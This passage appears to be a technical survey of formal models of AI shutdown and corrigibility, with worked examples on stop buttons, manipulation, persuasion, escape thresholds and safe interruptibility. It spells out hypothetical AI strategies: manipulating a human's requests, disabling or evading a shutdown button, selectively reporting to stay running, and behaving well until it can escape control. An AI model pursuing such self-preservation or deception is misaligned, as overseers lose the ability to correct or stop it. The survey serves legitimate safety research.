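Obedience matters even when the AI does what the human would have wanted. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if she comes to care only about being obeyed, the policy gives her −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

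This policy lacks what Turner calls *non-obstruction*, which requires that the human do no worse than under shutdown even if her preferences and behaviour change. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change that preserves her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

An AI that maximises the human's utility, as in the off-switch game, can also distort her requests. In another of their examples, the human has one of three preferences, and manipulation shifts her report to the next one. An AI that expects this shift manipulates her and then infers her true preference from the report, which gives an expected utility above 2/3. If its model of how she responds is wrong, it infers the wrong preference and she gets −2/3. If it does as she says without manipulating her, she gets 2/3 under either model.

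### An AI that takes the human's wish as given

In *Stop button*, tailcalled moves the remedy into the AI's objective. The AI evaluates each plan in two imagined worlds, one in which a human tries to press the stop button and one in which nobody does. In both, her wish is set from outside, so nothing the AI does can change it. Let B be a reward for being stopped by the button, and V the reward for the AI's ordinary task. The AI maximises

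B(if someone tries to stop it) + V(if nobody tries to stop it).

For the parcel robot, let B be 10 for a prompt stop and V be 10 for a full run. As before, disabling the button reduces V by 1 and misleading the person reduces it by 0.5:

| Robot's action | B, if she tries to press | V, if nobody tries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mislead the person | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
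| Press the button itself | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot gains nothing by misleading the person, because whatever she hears, she tries to press the button in the first world and never tries in the second. The robot also has no reason to press the button itself, since that would ruin the second world.

This removes one motive for manipulation but leaves the others. Suppose the misleading report *adds* 0.5 to V, because the person then asks fewer questions and the robot sorts faster. The total is now 20.5, so the robot misleads her. As a side effect, her chance of pressing in the real world falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Carey and Everitt give a formal example of this failure for *causal indifference*, an earlier method with nearly the same objective. In their example, the AI manipulates because doing so raises its ordinary reward, and this sometimes keeps a person who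 wants shutdown from asking for it. The human averages −1/4, when shutdown would have given her 0.

*Stop button* acknowledges further problems. The AI has an incentive to watch people closely for any sign that they want to press the button. It has no incentive to make its helpers stop when it stops, so a plan in which the AI shuts down while its drones go on to kill everyone scores highly on both terms. The threat of being stopped doesn't make the AI try to please anyone. The objective excludes only the AI's *own* influence on what people want, so if somebody else tampers with their minds, the AI acts on the resulting wishes.

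Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, questioned whether an AI trained in this way would behave well outside training. In the imagined worlds, people's wishes have no cause, but in reality people want an AI switched off because of what it has done. He pictured an AI that locks the doors to its button and tells the people outside that their wish doesn't count because it has ordinary causes. The reply was that training would also cover plans that give people good reason to object, so the AI would learn not to lock the doors. In the same discussion, Soares came to accept the central observation that an AI has no reason to deceive people about shutdown if it assumes that it can't affect whether they want to shut it down. He also noted that this assumption is false, so anyone could win money from the AI by betting that people will want it off as soon as it frightens them.

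The false assumption causes more problems when people need to give more than one instruction, as tailcalled explains in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*. Suppose an AI orders food for a meetup. In training, a hidden draw determines which food people should have, and they say they want it at random moments. The AI learns to listen because what they say is its only evidence about the draw. But at a real meetup, people object right after the AI proposes something they find unethical.

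For example, suppose an objection would immediately follow a proposal by chance one time in ten, and the AI starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against people reacting to its proposals. Three immediate objections in a row make the odds even, and five make them 100 to 1 in favour. If people's statements are reactions to its proposals, they give it no information about the hidden draw, so it has no reason to respect them. Training does little to prevent this, because it included too few such runs of coincidences to affect the AI's average score.

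The author thinks that a stop button may avoid the problem, since the AI shuts down before it has seen much evidence. Making the imagined people more realistic would make them react to the AI, which would give it back some control over what they want. The counterfactual human is therefore most useful for modelling a single yes-or-no correction, and is a poor model of an assistant that people steer all day.

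### Choosing what to reveal

An AI can also influence a human who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI reports. The standard model of this is *Bayesian persuasion*, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender publicly commits to a reporting rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver sees a message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her given those beliefs. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes this model and uses it to test language models as persuaders.

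Suppose an AI wants to keep running. A safe run is worth +1 to the human, a dangerous run −1 and shutdown 0, so she shuts the AI down if she thinks the chance of danger is above 0.5. The chance of danger is 0.6 before any report, so without information she always shuts it down.

The AI commits to reporting "safe" whenever it is safe and in two thirds of the dangerous cases. In 30 typical cases, 12 are safe and 18 are dangerous. It reports "safe" in all 12 safe cases and in 12 of the dangerous ones, so the chance of danger after a "safe" report is exactly 0.5. That isn't above her limit, so she lets it run. In the other 6 cases it reports "dangerous" and she shuts it down. It therefore runs in 24 of the 30 cases, or 80 per cent, although it is safe in only 40 per cent of them all. Her average payoff is (12 − 12)/30 = 0.

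| What the AI reports | How often it runs | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The truth every time | 40% | 0.4 |
| The rule above, which she knows | 80% | 0 |
| Always "safe", and she wrongly believes it | 100% | −0.2 |

(At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. If she needs a positive reason to let the AI run, it can report "safe" in 65 per cent of dangerous cases instead. It then runs 79 per cent of the time and she gets 0.01.)

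The AI can't do better than 80 per cent, because her beliefs after the report must average out to her belief before it. Cheng and You call this condition *Bayes plausibility*. If the AI runs in a share p of cases, her estimate of the danger is at most 0.5 in those cases and at most 1 in the rest, so the average is at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The average must equal 0.6, so p is at most 0.8. The general method, *concavification*, is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of the curve at the starting belief is the best the sender can achieve. Here the curve falls in a straight line from 1 at a belief of 0.5 to 0 at a belief of 1, so its height at 0.6 is 0.8.

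The first assumption to check is that the AI commits to a reporting rule before it sees the state. If it could choose its message after seeing the state, and the human had no way to verify the message, it would always report "safe". The human would know this, ignore the message and shut the AI down every time. So the AI gains from being bound to its rule. The assumption may suit a deployed model whose reporting people have measured over thousands of runs, but it suits a new model much less well.

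The human can do better if she commits too. Suppose she announces, before the AI picks its rule, that she will shut it down whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2. The AI can now report "safe" in only one sixth of dangerous cases, and it runs 50 per cent of the time. Her payoff rises from 0 to 0.3 because a limit stricter than her own payoffs justify makes the AI reveal more.

The example exposes a gap in shutdown instructability. When the report is "safe", carrying on is worth 0 to the human, the same as shutdown, so she can be vigilant without asking for shutdown. She does ask for it when the report is "dangerous". If the AI obeys her, its policy meets all three conditions, and her expected utility is exactly the 0 that the theorem guarantees. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. This AI seems to be an exception,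 because it doubles its running time by withholding information. Vigilance requires her to act well only on the information she has, which the AI chooses.

A sender can also use selective reporting to delay the receiver's action. Cheng and You describe a model due to Ely in which a good state can turn bad permanently. The sender's best rule is to say nothing until the receiver is about to act, then release information at random to delay her. Suppose the parcel robot has a 10 per cent chance of developing a lasting fault in each round, and the person stops it when she thinks a fault is more likely than not. Without news, her estimate is 47 per cent after six rounds and 52 per cent after seven, so the robot can stay silent for six. Once her estimate is 50 per cent, the chance of a new fault raises it to 55 in each further round. If the robot reports an existing fault with probability 2/11 per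 round, its silence brings her estimate back to 50 and she lets it continue.

### When beliefs and preferences change

In all these models, the human's preferences stay the same while the AI influences her beliefs or her request. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) allows her preferences to change too. Its *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a set of possible human reward functions to the usual states, actions and transitions. The AI's actions can move the human from one reward function to another, so she may score the same event differently at different times.

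Suppose the person beside the parcel robot starts out careful, and the robot can make her impatient by remarking all day on how slow the work is:

| Robot's policy | Score by her careful preferences | Score by her impatient preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her as she is and sort carefully | 6 | −1 |
| Make her impatient and sort fast | −2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The robot leaves the human alone if the modeller scores outcomes by her initial preferences, but it changes her preferences and scores 10 if the modeller uses her final ones. After the change, she doesn't want to press the button when the parcels fly past, so an obedient robot never receives the correction she would have made before.

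Training methods make this choice implicitly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), summarising the 2024 analysis by Carroll and colleagues in *Constructive Alignment*, write that methods that infer preferences from demonstrations favour early preferences, while training on human ratings favours the preferences people hold after the interaction. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious criterion, which accepts only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every reward function. In the table, only "do nothing" passes. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes and would probably often be the recommendation in practice.

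Their own model tracks the state of the world, the human's preferences and her beliefs, which can all change at every step. It separates the AI's action from the *interaction structure*, which is how the designers have set up the AI to present information and ask for input. This separation matters for a correction game because a company can make a stop button hard to find without the AI doing anything. Preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values, so an AI may satisfy one layer while undermining another.

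Kanwal and Tran then restrict which policies the AI may use. Three of their five constraints bear directly on manipulation:

- *Bounded influence* limits how far the AI moves the human's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she would object, looking back with her final preferences.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI to increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences.

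Reflective endorsement can't rule out manipulation by itself, since a person whom the robot has made impatient endorses what it did. Epistemic integrity is also a weaker constraint than it sounds. In the 80 per cent example, suppose the error in the human's belief about danger is the squared difference between her stated probability and the truth. Her expected error falls from 0.24 before the report to 0.20 after it, so the AI's rule passes. Any reporting rule would pass if the human updates correctly, because none could raise her expected error. The AI's rule would fail a constraint that compared its report with the most informative one it could have given.

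Bounded influence applies most directly to the impatient parcel sorter, but the printed formulas need some correction. Suppose her weight on speed is 0.3 under the baseline, and the robot raises it by 0.05 a day for five days, to 0.55. The distances from the baseline are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75. The constraint caps this running total, which keeps growing even after the robot stops influencing her. If she stays at 0.55, the total reaches 2 after five more days.

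A second cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it applies to the distance on each day. A cap of 0.25 therefore allows a sudden jump of 0.2 but rules out a slow drift that eventually reaches 0.3. Capping the change in distance from one day to the next would limit speed. The formulas also compare average preferences. If an AI is equally likely to push her weight to 0 or to 0.6, the average stays at 0.3 and the measured influence is zero, so comparing the whole distribution is safer.

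### Telling manipulation from welcome learning

The definitions disagree about quite simple cases:

| What the AI does | Turner's shoe test | Shutdown instructability | Bounded influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops her from requesting shutdown, whatever she wants | Manipulation | Excluded if she ever needs to ask | Allowed if her preferences don't change |
| Reverses her request, then does the opposite | Not manipulation, since the result still follows her wishes | Excluded as disobedient | Allowed if her preferences don't change |
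| Uses the 80 per cent reporting rule | Not manipulation, though it filters the facts | Allowed | Allowed if her preferences don't change |
| Makes her impatient | Depends on whether the test varies her old wishes or her new ones | Allowed if her new preferences define her utility | Excluded beyond the limit |

The reporting rule gets past all three, but we can detect it by comparing her payoff with the 0.4 she would have earned under full disclosure. A modeller who includes any communication should also compute the human's payoff under full disclosure, and treat the difference as the human's loss from the AI's influence. That comparison needs some care with real people, because they may miss the one line that matters when an AI discloses everything.

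No such benchmark exists for changes in preferences. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and that some of these changes are good. Their bounded-influence constraint therefore depends on the choice of baseline. For a teaching program, they suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, because comparing with an untaught student would make every successful lesson look like excessive influence. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. On their account, the model can be used to formulate the question of which changes count as improvements, but answering it requires normative judgment.

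A model that records only a person's preferences can't distinguish between very different ways of changing them. Suppose the weight she gives to careful handling rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The robot may have shown her a crate of returned glassware, or it may have sounded an alarm whenever she looked impatient. The recorded change is the same in both cases.

One could extend the shoe test by varying the facts as well as her wishes, running the game again with the same AI policy in a world where nothing broke. If the robot has no crate to show her and her weight stays at 0.3, her change of mind depended on the glassware. If the weight still rises to 0.6, the robot would have changed her mind whatever had happened to the parcels. This seems a reasonable test for preferences that rest on facts. It is much less useful when an AI changes someone's taste in music, or how much she values her own time,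 because there may be no fact that the change should depend on.

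## Choosing when the human can intervene

An AI can influence or block a correction only before it takes effect, so the intervention time determines how many chances the AI gets. In Turner's painted room, an AI that toggled the terminal on turn 1 shut the human out, while one that waited until turn 2 was too late to stop her first correction. But a person usually learns more about an AI the longer she watches it, so she has less information if she intervenes early.

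### Paying early to affect a later press

Suppose the parcel robot knows that the person will press the button after the fifth of its ten parcels, and it can disable the button only at the start. Disabling the button lets it keep the reward from the last five parcels. The most reward it would give up at the start to do this is 5 with a discount factor of 1, 2.4 with a factor of 0.9, about 0.5 with 0.7, and 0.06 with 0.5.

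Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a general version of this, his Third Theorem, for agents that may have no discount factor. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness from his Second Theorem, and it represents how well the agent achieves its goal at each step by a number. It adds two conditions:

- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between two courses of events with the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown.
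- *Patience*: the agent would give up some amount *e* at an earlier step to gain a given multiple of *e* later, and it would refuse an extra *e* at the earlier step if that meant losing a given multiple of *e* later.

Such an agent will give up *e* early, either to prevent a later shutdown or to bring one about. By Completeness, it either likes a course of events that continues at least as much as one that a press cuts short, or it prefers the one cut short. If it likes continuing at least as much, it likes the patient trade even more, so by Transitivity it will give up *e* early to avoid the press. If it prefers the press, it also prefers the press to continuing with an extra *e* now and less later, so it will give up *e* to have the press.

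Thornley again uses the example of the fact-discovering agent. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether, at the second step, it shuts down or keeps running and finds nothing. Then it prefers "no facts, then 101" to "50 facts, then shutdown", so it will forgo 50 facts now to prevent a button press at the next step.

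The theorem is a reason not to rely on deterring an AI by making it give something up to disable the button. This works only if the AI would have to give up more than it is willing to, and a more patient AI will give up more. Designers can't simply build an impatient AI, because it would also neglect any task whose benefits take a while to arrive. The theorem doesn't specify how much an AI would have to give up in any particular system, though, and it doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences.

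### Assuming that the signal will come

A designer might try to remove an AI's motive for tampering by making it assume that the shutdown signal will come whatever it does. A toy model shows how this can fail. The AI starts in a yard and a human operator starts in a lounge. There is also a control room and a forbidden room. The AI receives a reward of 3 for each point it makes in the forbidden room and 1 for each point it makes elsewhere. It loses 1,000 if it doesn't react to the shutdown signal.

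If the AI enters the forbidden room, the operator goes to the control room to send the signal. But if the AI has first visited the lounge and tied the operator's shoelaces together, the operator can't move. The AI compares plans by simulating them, always assuming that the signal will arrive. It goes to the lounge, ties the shoelaces and earns points in the forbidden room for the rest of the run.

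Suppose, for illustration, that the run lasts ten turns, the trip to the lounge takes two of them, and the signal arrives after two turns in the forbidden room if the operator is free to walk. Staying in the yard earns 10, going straight to the forbidden room earns 6, and tying the shoelaces first earns 24. The AI would obey the signal if it came, so the penalty of 1,000 never applies and the AI would pass a test of obedience.

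The assumption fixes whether the signal comes but not when, so the AI still gains by delaying it. One repair could be to have the AI assume a stopping time that its actions can't change. If it assumes a stop after six turns, going straight to the forbidden room is worth 18 and tying the shoelaces first is worth 12. It therefore leaves the operator alone, and the operator stops it after two turns. The repaired AI still walks into the forbidden room every time, because it believes this won't bring the signal sooner. Like the AI in *Stop button*, it would also go back to manipulating the operator if that made the points easier to score.

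### A constant risk of shutdown

An AI may not know when a correction will come, only that one could come at any step. Saklakov (2026) models this case in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. If it stays under human control, people shut it down for good with probability p at each step. It can instead "confront" them, permanently escaping their control at a one-time cost C.

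If the AI stays, it survives each step with probability 1 − p. With a discount factor of γ, every step therefore counts γ(1 − p) times as much as the one before, and the total is

1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 1/0.0199, or about 50.25. If the AI escapes, it loses C and receives no reward during the takeover step, then receives 1 per step for ever. Escaping is therefore worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, or 99 − C here. The AI escapes if C is below 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk.

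The threshold depends heavily on the risk. With the discount factor still at 0.99:

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying | Escape pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.02 | Never pays, even if free |

A less patient AI will give up less to escape. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the threshold is about 3.7. If the AI gives up nothing by escaping, it escapes only if γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), a simpler form of Saklakov's formula. For a 1 per cent risk, γ must exceed about 0.91.

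The reward lost during the takeover step matters little to a patient AI but much more to a short-sighted one. If the AI earned its usual 1 during that step, the threshold in the main example would rise only from 48.75 to 49.75. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, staying is worth 1.33 and escaping without penalty is worth only 1, so the AI stays, and Saklakov concludes that such agents essentially never confront. But if the takeover step gave a reward of 1, escaping would be worth 2, and the AI would accept a penalty of up to 0.67 to do it. Every AI that values the future at all would then escape if it could do so without penalty. The reassuring result about short-sighted agents therefore depends on the assumption that the AI earns nothing during the takeover step.

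Saklakov also claims, drawing on Turner's work, that almost every reward function leads a misaligned AI to take over. His threshold doesn't support such a general claim, because an AI in the main example doesn't escape if the penalty for escaping is 50. The companion result, that an aligned AI never confronts people, is true by definition, since he represents alignment as a penalty too large for confrontation to be worthwhile.

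### When escape can fail and waiting can help

Saklakov assumes that escape always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability s, and people shut the AI down for good when it fails, escaping is worth 99s − C. Even if C is zero, an attempt must succeed more than 51 per cent of the time to beat staying. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the value of C needed to deter escape drops from 48.75 to about 29. Better containment can therefore deter an AI by lowering s, without changing what the AI values.

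He also assumes that waiting never helps the AI, so it either escapes at once or never does. This is correct within his model. If escaping now is worth V, waiting one step and then escaping is worth 1 + 0.9801V, which is less than V whenever V exceeds 50.25, the value of staying. He concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced the cost.

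That complication can reverse the model's verdict. Let C be 5, and let the chance of success be 40 per cent now but 90 per cent after 20 steps, perhaps because the AI has gained access to more systems in the meantime:

| Plan | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Escape now | 34.6 |
| Never escape | 50.25 |
| Stay for 20 steps, then escape | 72.9 |

The AI's best plan is to behave well until it has become more capable. For 20 steps it behaves exactly like an AI that never means to escape. Someone who compared only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the AI is safe.

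Announcing the intervention time has a similar effect. An AI facing an escape cost of 60 never escapes under a constant 1 per cent risk of shutdown. If its overseers replace that risk with a shutdown scheduled for the end of step 50, the AI escapes at step 50, when escaping is worth 99 − 60 = 39 and staying is worth 1. It waits until then because delay lets it collect more reward and postpone the cost. Its overseers therefore can't use its good behaviour over the first 49 steps to predict what it will do at step 50.

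### Trust or preempt

The person's decision to shut the AI down may depend on what she expects it to do. Saklakov models this with a second game in which the human either trusts the AI or shuts it down preemptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights. He argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by fighting a trusting human, because she will expect it to fight and shut it down first, but that mutual trust can last if the AI would lose by fighting.

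The two halves of the paper don't fit together well. The AI gains from fighting only because there is a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, but a human who really trusted the AI would never shut it down. Without that risk, staying is worth 100 and escaping at most 99, so the AI has no reason to fight her. Saklakov acknowledges that the incentive might change with the human's intentions but keeps it fixed.

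A human does better to make the risk of shutdown depend on how the AI behaves than to try to end the conflict by promising never to intervene, since she could then no longer correct the AI. Suppose good behaviour reduces the AI's reward by a tenth but lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step. Staying is then worth 0.9 × 91 = 81.9, and escaping is better for the AI only if it uses up less than about 17 in reward. A model with a fixed p leaves out the effect of behaviour on risk, much as the first parcel example did when the person pressed at random.

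### Shutting down now or looking again

The human is deciding whether to shut down a newly deployed AI, which she thinks is good with probability 0.7. Shutting it down now is worth 0 to her, and running it is worth +10 if it is good. She will learn for certain whether it is good or bad at a second look. If it is bad, running it is worth −2 if she stops it then and −40 if nobody ever stops it.

If she had no second look, leaving the AI on would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so she should shut it down. With a second look and a switch that still works, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. But suppose a bad AI removes the switch before the second look with probability q. Waiting is then worth

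0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (2(1 − q) + 40q) = 6.4 − 11.4q.

Waiting therefore beats shutting down only if q is below about 0.56. The limit depends on how much she trusts the AI to begin with:

| Her probability that the AI is good | Waiting pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 1 |

Above 0.8, she would leave the AI running even if she could never look again. The limit also falls if the second look is unreliable. If it catches a bad AI only 80 per cent of the time and makes her stop a good one 10 per cent of the time, then at 0.7 waiting is worthwhile only if q is below 0.375.

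The value of q depends on whether a bad AI chooses to tamper with the switch. Suppose its payoff is 10 if nobody stops it and 1 if she stops it at the second look, and an attempt to remove the switch succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It will try if the attempt itself lowers its payoff by less than 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If the reduction is 2, q is 0.7, and she should shut the AI down now even though it is probably good. If she can raise the reduction above 6.3, q falls to 0 and waiting is worth 6.4 to her. So protecting the switch benefits her even if the AI turns out to be good, because she can leave it running.

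The human could also look without warning. If she has an even chance of looking before the AI has tampered, q drops from 0.7 to 0.35 and waiting is worth about 2.4. This works only until the AI learns to tamper sooner.

### Choosing the moment to look

Mathematicians call the general problem *optimal stopping*. Someone watches a process unfold and must decide when to act, knowing that waiting brings information but also has drawbacks. Here, one drawback is that the human may lose the chance to intervene.

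To add this to the example, let a bad AI have a 50 per cent chance each day of showing its first sign of trouble, and let the sign stay visible afterwards. By day 3, then, it has shown a sign with probability 87.5 per cent. Each day it also has some chance of removing the switch. The human gets one look, stops the AI if she sees a sign and otherwise leaves it running. A good AI never shows a sign, and stopping a bad one still leaves her with −2 whichever day she does it. The value of waiting is:

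| Daily chance that a bad AI removes the switch | Look on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 3.55 | 4.98 | 5.69 | 6.04 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.93 | 2.27 | 2.01 | 1.52 |
| 20% | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.62 | −1.38 |
| 30% | −1.01 | −0.81 | −1.58 | −2.43 | −3.14 |

If the switch is safe, she should look as late as possible. If the risk to the switch is 10 per cent a day, the best day to look is day 3, and at 20 per cent it is day 2. At 30 per cent, no single look is worth waiting for, and she should shut the AI down at once.

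The last result changes if she can look every day for free. Waiting is then worth 1.14 even at a daily risk of 30 per cent, and it remains worthwhile up to about 39 per cent. One day without a sign raises her probability that the AI is good from 0.70 to 0.82, which is high enough that she would leave it on even if she could not look again. That reasoning depends on bad AIs being unable to suppress signs. If the AI from the 20-step example can suppress them, a day without signs is no evidence that it is good, and daily looks are worthless.

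A modeller who wants to recommend when the human should intervene therefore needs to estimate how fast evidence arrives and how fast control is lost. The model should allow the AI to influence both rates.

### When the AI opens the window

In all these examples the human can act on her own initiative while the switch works. In *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, she can intervene only if the AI asks. An already trained AI proposes an action at every step, and a control layer around it decides whether to *play* (carry out the proposal) or *ask*. At the same time, the human decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the AI asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends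 on the AI's readiness to ask.

Their main guarantee is that, under two conditions, if an AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in one state, the switch does not harm the human.

The game must be a *Markov potential game*, which has a single function, called the potential, that describes both players' incentives. When only one player changes policy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each player's expected total reward is therefore the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

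Overman and Bayati call the remaining condition the *ask-burden assumption*. It requires that the human's private term does not fall when the AI stops asking, which rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

Suppose that playing instead of asking raises the AI's value by 3. The AI's private term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so the potential must also have risen by 3. The human's value changes by the same 3 plus the change in her private term. By assumption that change is not negative, so she gains at least 3. If she did benefit from being asked, and her private term fell by 5, she would lose 2 and the guarantee would fail.

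A one-round game is the simplest way to show how much the potential condition requires. In this game, a correction changes the AI's payoff by x and the human's by y. If the players go through all four combinations of moves and back to the start, with one player switching at a time, the potential must return to its starting value. The payoff changes of the players who switch must therefore sum to zero. Fixed penalties for asking and overseeing cancel out, which leaves two changes. When the AI switches from playing to asking under an overseeing human, its payoff changes by x, and when the human then switches from overseeing to trusting, her payoff changes by −y. So x − y must be 0, which means the correction must be worth exactly as much to the AI as to the human.

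The parcel robot fails this condition because a press takes away its reward but benefits the person. The theorem therefore can't show that an AI with its own goals is safe to leave alone. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers, and the result is useful for that purpose. The simplest way to meet the specification is to train both players on the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Designers can write such a reward without knowing what the underlying AI was trained to maximise.

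They also prove approximate versions. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, and the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can harm the human by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 40, so it allows a large loss over a long run even when the differences per step are small.

If the players share a reward and some safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that uses as little oversight as possible, and neither player can improve on it alone without making it unsafe. But the game can also have bad equilibria. If the AI never asks, overseeing achieves nothing and incurs a penalty, so the human should trust. But when the human always trusts, the AI achieves nothing by asking. Both players can therefore be stuck with an unsafe action that neither can prevent alone. Overman and Bayati cite a guarantee that players who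 learn separately in such games approach an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be unsafe.

### What the players learned

The players did find safe equilibria in the experiments. In the first experiment, an AI learned an efficient route to a goal on a 10 × 12 grid, and the experimenters then put lava in three places along it. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random moves that avoided immediate danger. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while both players' rates of intervention fell from about 50 per cent to 28 per cent.

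Those penalties make the bad equilibrium easy to avoid. When the AI proposes to enter lava, asking is worthwhile as long as the human oversees more than 0.2 per cent of the time (0.1/50), and both players started near 50 per cent. The bad equilibrium would be harder to avoid if the human had almost stopped overseeing at the start.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant receives an incomplete instruction. In one, the user wants to give guests access to a smart lock, and the assistant must establish which guests and for how long. Two language models with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30, in ten runs:

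| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4, so the two models learned when to coordinate without exchanging messages. The experimenters had marked the risky steps in the scenarios and set the penalties, and neither player had anything to gain from avoiding oversight. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

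### Interruptions during learning

In the Oversight Game, the AI is supposed to learn from the human's interventions. But when people interrupt an AI that is still learning its task, designers may not want it to learn from the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go outside to carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

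Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily change the agent's policy but not its task. Their scheme has three parts: a rule for when an interruption may begin, a policy that the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that an interruption takes effect when someone calls for it. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

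Their counterexample shows how an agent that plans around interruptions can end up avoiding them. The environment has two states, and the discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 or move to state 2 and earn 1. In state 2, it can keep earning 1 per step, but an interruption there forces it back to state 1 with no reward for that step. Without interruptions, moving to state 2 is worth 2 and staying in state 1 for good is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it.

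Whether a learning agent makes this mistake depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, keep a score for each action in each state. After every step, both move the score of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted score of a next action. Q-learning uses the highest-scoring next action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

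In the two-state example, with interruptions taking effect half the time, the scores for state 1 settle at:

| | Move to state 2 | Stay in state 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.00 | 1.90 | Move |
| Sarsa | 1.63 | 1.80 | Stay |

The score for staying is 1.90 under Q-learning because Q-learning calculates it as if the agent will move at the next step. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough, and report that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, with unmodified Sarsa as not safely interruptible. Overman and Bayati trained their language models with a policy-gradient method.

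The usual explanation is that Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy*. Later work found these labels unreliable because one generalisation of Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning, so it is safer to check the update rule itself.

A modeller can also lose the protection by writing the interruption into the wrong part of the game. If the rules say that state 2 itself sends the agent back half the time, Q-learning treats state 2 as unreliable and gives moving there a value of 1.63, the same as Sarsa does. In Turner's terms, the interruption has to be in the policy modification function f, not the transition function T. This is harder to arrange with several learners, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies. If a person keeps stopping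 the first robot on a conveyor belt, the second learns to work around a stopped neighbour, so the interruption has become part of the second robot's environment.

The proof for Q-learning requires θ to start below 1 and approach it gradually. If people interrupted an agent every time it reached some state, it would never learn what its own choice there would have led to. One valid schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so the button fails 10 per cent of the time on the 100th visit and 1 per cent of the time on the 10,000th. Failures are therefore most common early on, when the agent is least competent. An operator who needs the button to work every time would have to give up the guarantee in the states where she uses the button.

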